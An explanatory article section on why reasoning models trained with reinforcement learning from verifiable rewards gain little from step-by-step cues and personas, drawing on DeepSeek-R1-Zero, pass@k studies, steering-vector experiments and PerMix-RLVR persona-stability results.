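The format of the prompt could also distort the comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and tuned models identical prompts. It acknowledges that this may have disadvantaged the tuned models, because their training had prepared them for chat-format questions. The study therefore retested 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own format. A test of cues should likewise use both a plain document and a chat.

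Even then, ordinary tuning changes too much at once, because it teaches a model to obey requests as well as to write carefully. Context distillation would isolate the default better. Researchers could distill a prompt that implies a careful author into a base model, without training it on any instructions, and then measure how much a different careful cue still adds. In the numerical example, the gain should fall from 20 points to about 2. Reliably detecting a 20-point gain would take about 100 questions per condition, compared with about 4,000 for a 2-point gain.

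## Why do reasoning models gain still less from them?

Developers train reasoning models largely with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which final answers are correct, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The resulting model writes out its working by default, so adding the step-by-step phrase helps little. RLVR may also make a model's accuracy depend less on personas, but the evidence for that is weaker.

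### How rewarding answers produces working

The clearest public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, without instruction tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

DeepSeek put each question into a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first reasons and then answers, with markers around each part. The template ended with "Assistant:", so it was the start of a document, much like a prompt written using the continuation heuristic.

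The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answers to math problems with the known solutions and ran tests on code. It also gave a reward for using the markers correctly, but it never graded the reasoning. The training then scored each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, leaving aside the reward for markers. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If eight answers include working and all four correct ones are among them, the average advantage is about 0.58 for the answers with working and −0.58 for the rest. The model therefore learns to write out its working, even though no rule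 rewards that.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the answer limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, about four-fifths of the way through training.

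R1-Zero's prompt template included an instruction to reason first, but no instruction to write long answers, check its work or make second attempts. The model learned those habits from the reward. A user who adds "think step by step" is asking a reasoning model for something it already does, which fits Wharton's finding that the request added only about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini.

### New reasoning or more frequent reasoning?

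Wang and Zhou found that a base model could already write worked solutions but ranked them below short answers. If RLVR mainly moves such solutions up the ranking, it permanently makes the same change that a good cue makes for one prompt.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability *p* per attempt,

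pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. In 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each one. Training then raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters had a solve rate about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

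Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the correct answers to 25 GSM8K questions that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of the questions, at least one of these answers had sound reasoning. They also found, on only two AIME problems, that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the likelier of its own. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern of better accuracy without broader coverage in two smaller Qwen models.

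Other researchers dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds no new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Jinkun Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain in the total. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

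A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts would still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Better evidence comes from whole families of problems that a model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after staged training. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that an image-reading model solved none of the harder mazes with up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

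*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Because errors compound, raising a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 90% raises its chance of completing a ten-step problem from about 0.1% to 35%. The model can then solve problems it almost never solved before, without learning any new kind of step. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still calls the debate unresolved.

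For prompting, whether RLVR makes models write out their working by default matters more than whether it ever adds new skills. Both sides of the debate over new skills agree that it makes correct solutions more frequent.

### Knowing when to check

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to recreate reasoning models by steering base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a *steering vector*, a pattern that pushes the base model towards that type of reasoning when added to its activations.

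The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

For reasoning models trained purely by RLVR, this method recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The largest base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its reasoning version. For models that learned to reason by copying a stronger model's answers, it recovered only 11% of the gap.

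Random vectors lowered accuracy, so the learned vectors mattered. But the reasoning model still determined when to use them, and the researchers had trained the vectors to reproduce its tokens. On harder math problems, the method recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap for the two larger RLVR models. It recovered 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained on written examples before reinforcement learning. The released DeepSeek-R1 also had both kinds of training, so the 76% figure may not apply to it.

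These results suggest that the step-by-step phrase is inherently limited, because it can get a model to start writing steps but doesn't indicate which step needs checking. RLVR seems to partly teach models when to check.

### What the reward does to styles

RLVR could also change how a model responds to personas. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, analyze this with a formula. Let V be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An idealized version of RLVR looks for the model π that maximizes

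J(π) = E[V] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the chance of a correct answer. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref, and β sets its size. The best possible model gives each answer *y* the probability

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × e^(V/β) ÷ Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and leaves wrong answers unchanged.

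Now group the answers by style, such as their tone, vocabulary and format. If a fraction μ of the answers in a style are correct, training multiplies that style's total share by

μ × e^(1/β) + (1 − μ) = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ

before the same rescaling. A style that is right more often therefore gains at the expense of one that is right less often. The table uses the careful and careless answers from the earlier example, with β chosen so that e^(1/β) is 10.

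| Style | Share before | Correct before | Multiplier | Share after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 90% | 9.1 | 33% | 98.9% |
| Careless | 80% | 40% | 4.6 | 67% | 87.0% |

Overall accuracy rises from 50% to about 91%. The change in shares alone would raise it only to about 57%, so most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy within each style. In the mixture formula, a cue changes only the shares, so it cannot improve accuracy within a style.

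Oh and colleagues describe the reward as a filter that favors competent styles, but in this example the filter is weak. Even if β shrinks to almost zero, the careful share can't rise above 36%, because careless answers are sometimes correct too and the filter removes only styles that never succeed.

The formula still predicts that accuracy will vary less between personas after training. Suppose one persona makes every answer careful and another makes every answer careless. Before training, the careless persona is right 40% of the time and the careful one 90%, a ratio of 0.44. Training raises the ratio to 0.88.

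But that prediction assumes that the training prompts included the personas, which plain RLVR doesn't do. Real training also falls well short of the ideal. In one run with no penalty (β = 0), Yue and colleagues raised average accuracy on the whole training set only from 26.1% to 42.5%, whereas the formula predicts perfect accuracy on every training problem the model could ever solve. On similar test problems, the trained models' accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the share that the base model could solve in 256 attempts. Oh and colleagues don't include β in their list of training settings, so the formula can't predict the size of the effect in their own experiment.

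### Do personas matter less after RLVR?

Oh and colleagues measured sensitivity to personas with a *persona stability score*:

stability = accuracy with the worst persona ÷ accuracy with the best persona

A score of 1 means every persona gives the same accuracy. The researchers used 16 personas, including a physics professor, a carpenter, a kindergartener and someone "dumb and lazy".

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen3 models scored between 88% and 97%, Llama models between 50% and 93%, and Gemma models between 50% and 92%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored about 8 points lower with the "dumb and lazy" persona than with the physics professor persona, while Qwen3-32B scored less than 1 point lower.

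This is only a correlation, because the three families differ in much more than their use of RLVR. Only the largest of the five Qwen3 models was trained directly with RLVR, while the four smaller ones learned by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93 without RLVR.

The score also tends to favor accurate models. A 10-point gap between 40% and 50% gives a stability of 0.80, while the same gap between 80% and 90% gives 0.89. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen3 model was about as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter Llama but scored 0.88 to Llama's 0.71.

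Oh and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled experiment in which they trained every version from the same model on GSM8K problems. They call the starting model "Base", but it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. Their method, PerMix-RLVR, adds a random persona to each training prompt and otherwise works like plain RLVR. Supervised tuning trains the model to copy written solutions.

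| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K stability | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 worst and best persona | MATH500 stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.5 | 0.956 | 42.5 | 28.6, 46.0 | 0.619 |
| Supervised tuning | 75.8 | 0.951 | 34.6 | 30.3, 37.2 | 0.805 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 0.949 | 45.8 | 37.6, 48.2 | 0.764 |
| Plain RLVR | 86.1 | 0.959 | 46.8 | 34.0, 49.6 | 0.675 |
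| PerMix-RLVR | 86.4 | 0.975 | 47.1 | 41.0, 48.6 | 0.818 |

Plain RLVR barely changed stability on GSM8K and raised it by only 0.056 on MATH500. Supervised tuning raised stability far more on MATH500, but mostly because the best persona became much worse. A high stability score can therefore mean that every persona does about equally badly.

The gain from plain RLVR is also smaller than an unexplained difference between two measurements of the starting model, which scored 0.715 on MATH500 in the comparison of public models but 0.619 here. On other tests, plain RLVR lowered stability slightly, from 0.741 to 0.721 on easy coding problems and from 0.286 to 0.250 on AIME.

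So the experiment provides little evidence that ordinary RLVR makes models robust to personas, and better evidence for training with personas in the prompt. PerMix-RLVR was hardly more accurate than ordinary RLVR on average, but it raised accuracy with the worst persona by 7 points on MATH500.

But neither version was much like a modern reasoning model. The training made one pass through the problems and limited answers to 512 tokens, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Longer training might have a larger effect on stability.

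A persona can lower a model's accuracy without affecting what it knows. When told it was a kindergartener and asked for the distance between two points, the starting model replied, "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10," which fit the character but was a wrong answer. The version with supervised tuning ignored the character and solved the problem. The plain RLVR version began with the same excuse, then wrote "Oh wait" and started working on the problem.

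### What developers recommend

Developers' advice only partly matches these measurements. In its September 2024 guide to its first reasoning models, OpenAI told users to keep prompts simple and not to ask for a chain of thought, because the models already reason internally. By 2025 it also suggested trying a prompt without examples first.

In 2025, Anthropic advised users of Claude's extended thinking mode to begin with a general request to think hard about the task, and to prescribe steps only if that failed. But its guide to system prompts from the same period said that giving Claude a role could greatly improve its performance, including its accuracy on complex work such as legal analysis. Most controlled tests of expert personas found no such gain in accuracy, although they mainly used exam questions with short answers.

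Strong models often do as well without examples on familiar problems, and DeepSeek advised against using them with R1 because they consistently made its results worse. Google's 2025 guide for Gemini, which recommended always including examples, was therefore too broad. Examples still helped GPT-5 a great deal on unfamiliar rules, such as MatheMagic's altered arithmetic. Developers often revise their prompting guides, so the current wording may differ.

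### What the prompt still does

A prompt can supply facts that the model doesn't know. DeepSeek-R1 got 97.3% on a set of math problems but only 30.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model can calculate the product of two numbers even if it has never seen the answer, but reasoning usually won't give it an obscure person's birthday. Unlike an expert persona, a document in the prompt can supply that date.

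Prompts still control format and tone, but rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself make a model good at following instructions about them. R1-Zero satisfied all the instructions in only 46.6% of prompts on IF-Eval, a test of explicit requirements such as length and layout. The final R1, which also learned from written examples and from rewards for helpfulness, reached 83.3%. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, plain RLVR lowered the starting model's score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06, while PerMix-RLVR raised it to 3.41.

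Finally, a user can influence how much work the model does. Guo and colleagues report that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems but sometimes still reasons about them for far too long. Asking for a quick answer can save time, and asking the model to check every case may be worth the wait on a hard problem. Some developers offer a setting for this, which does more directly what "Let's think step by step" once did.
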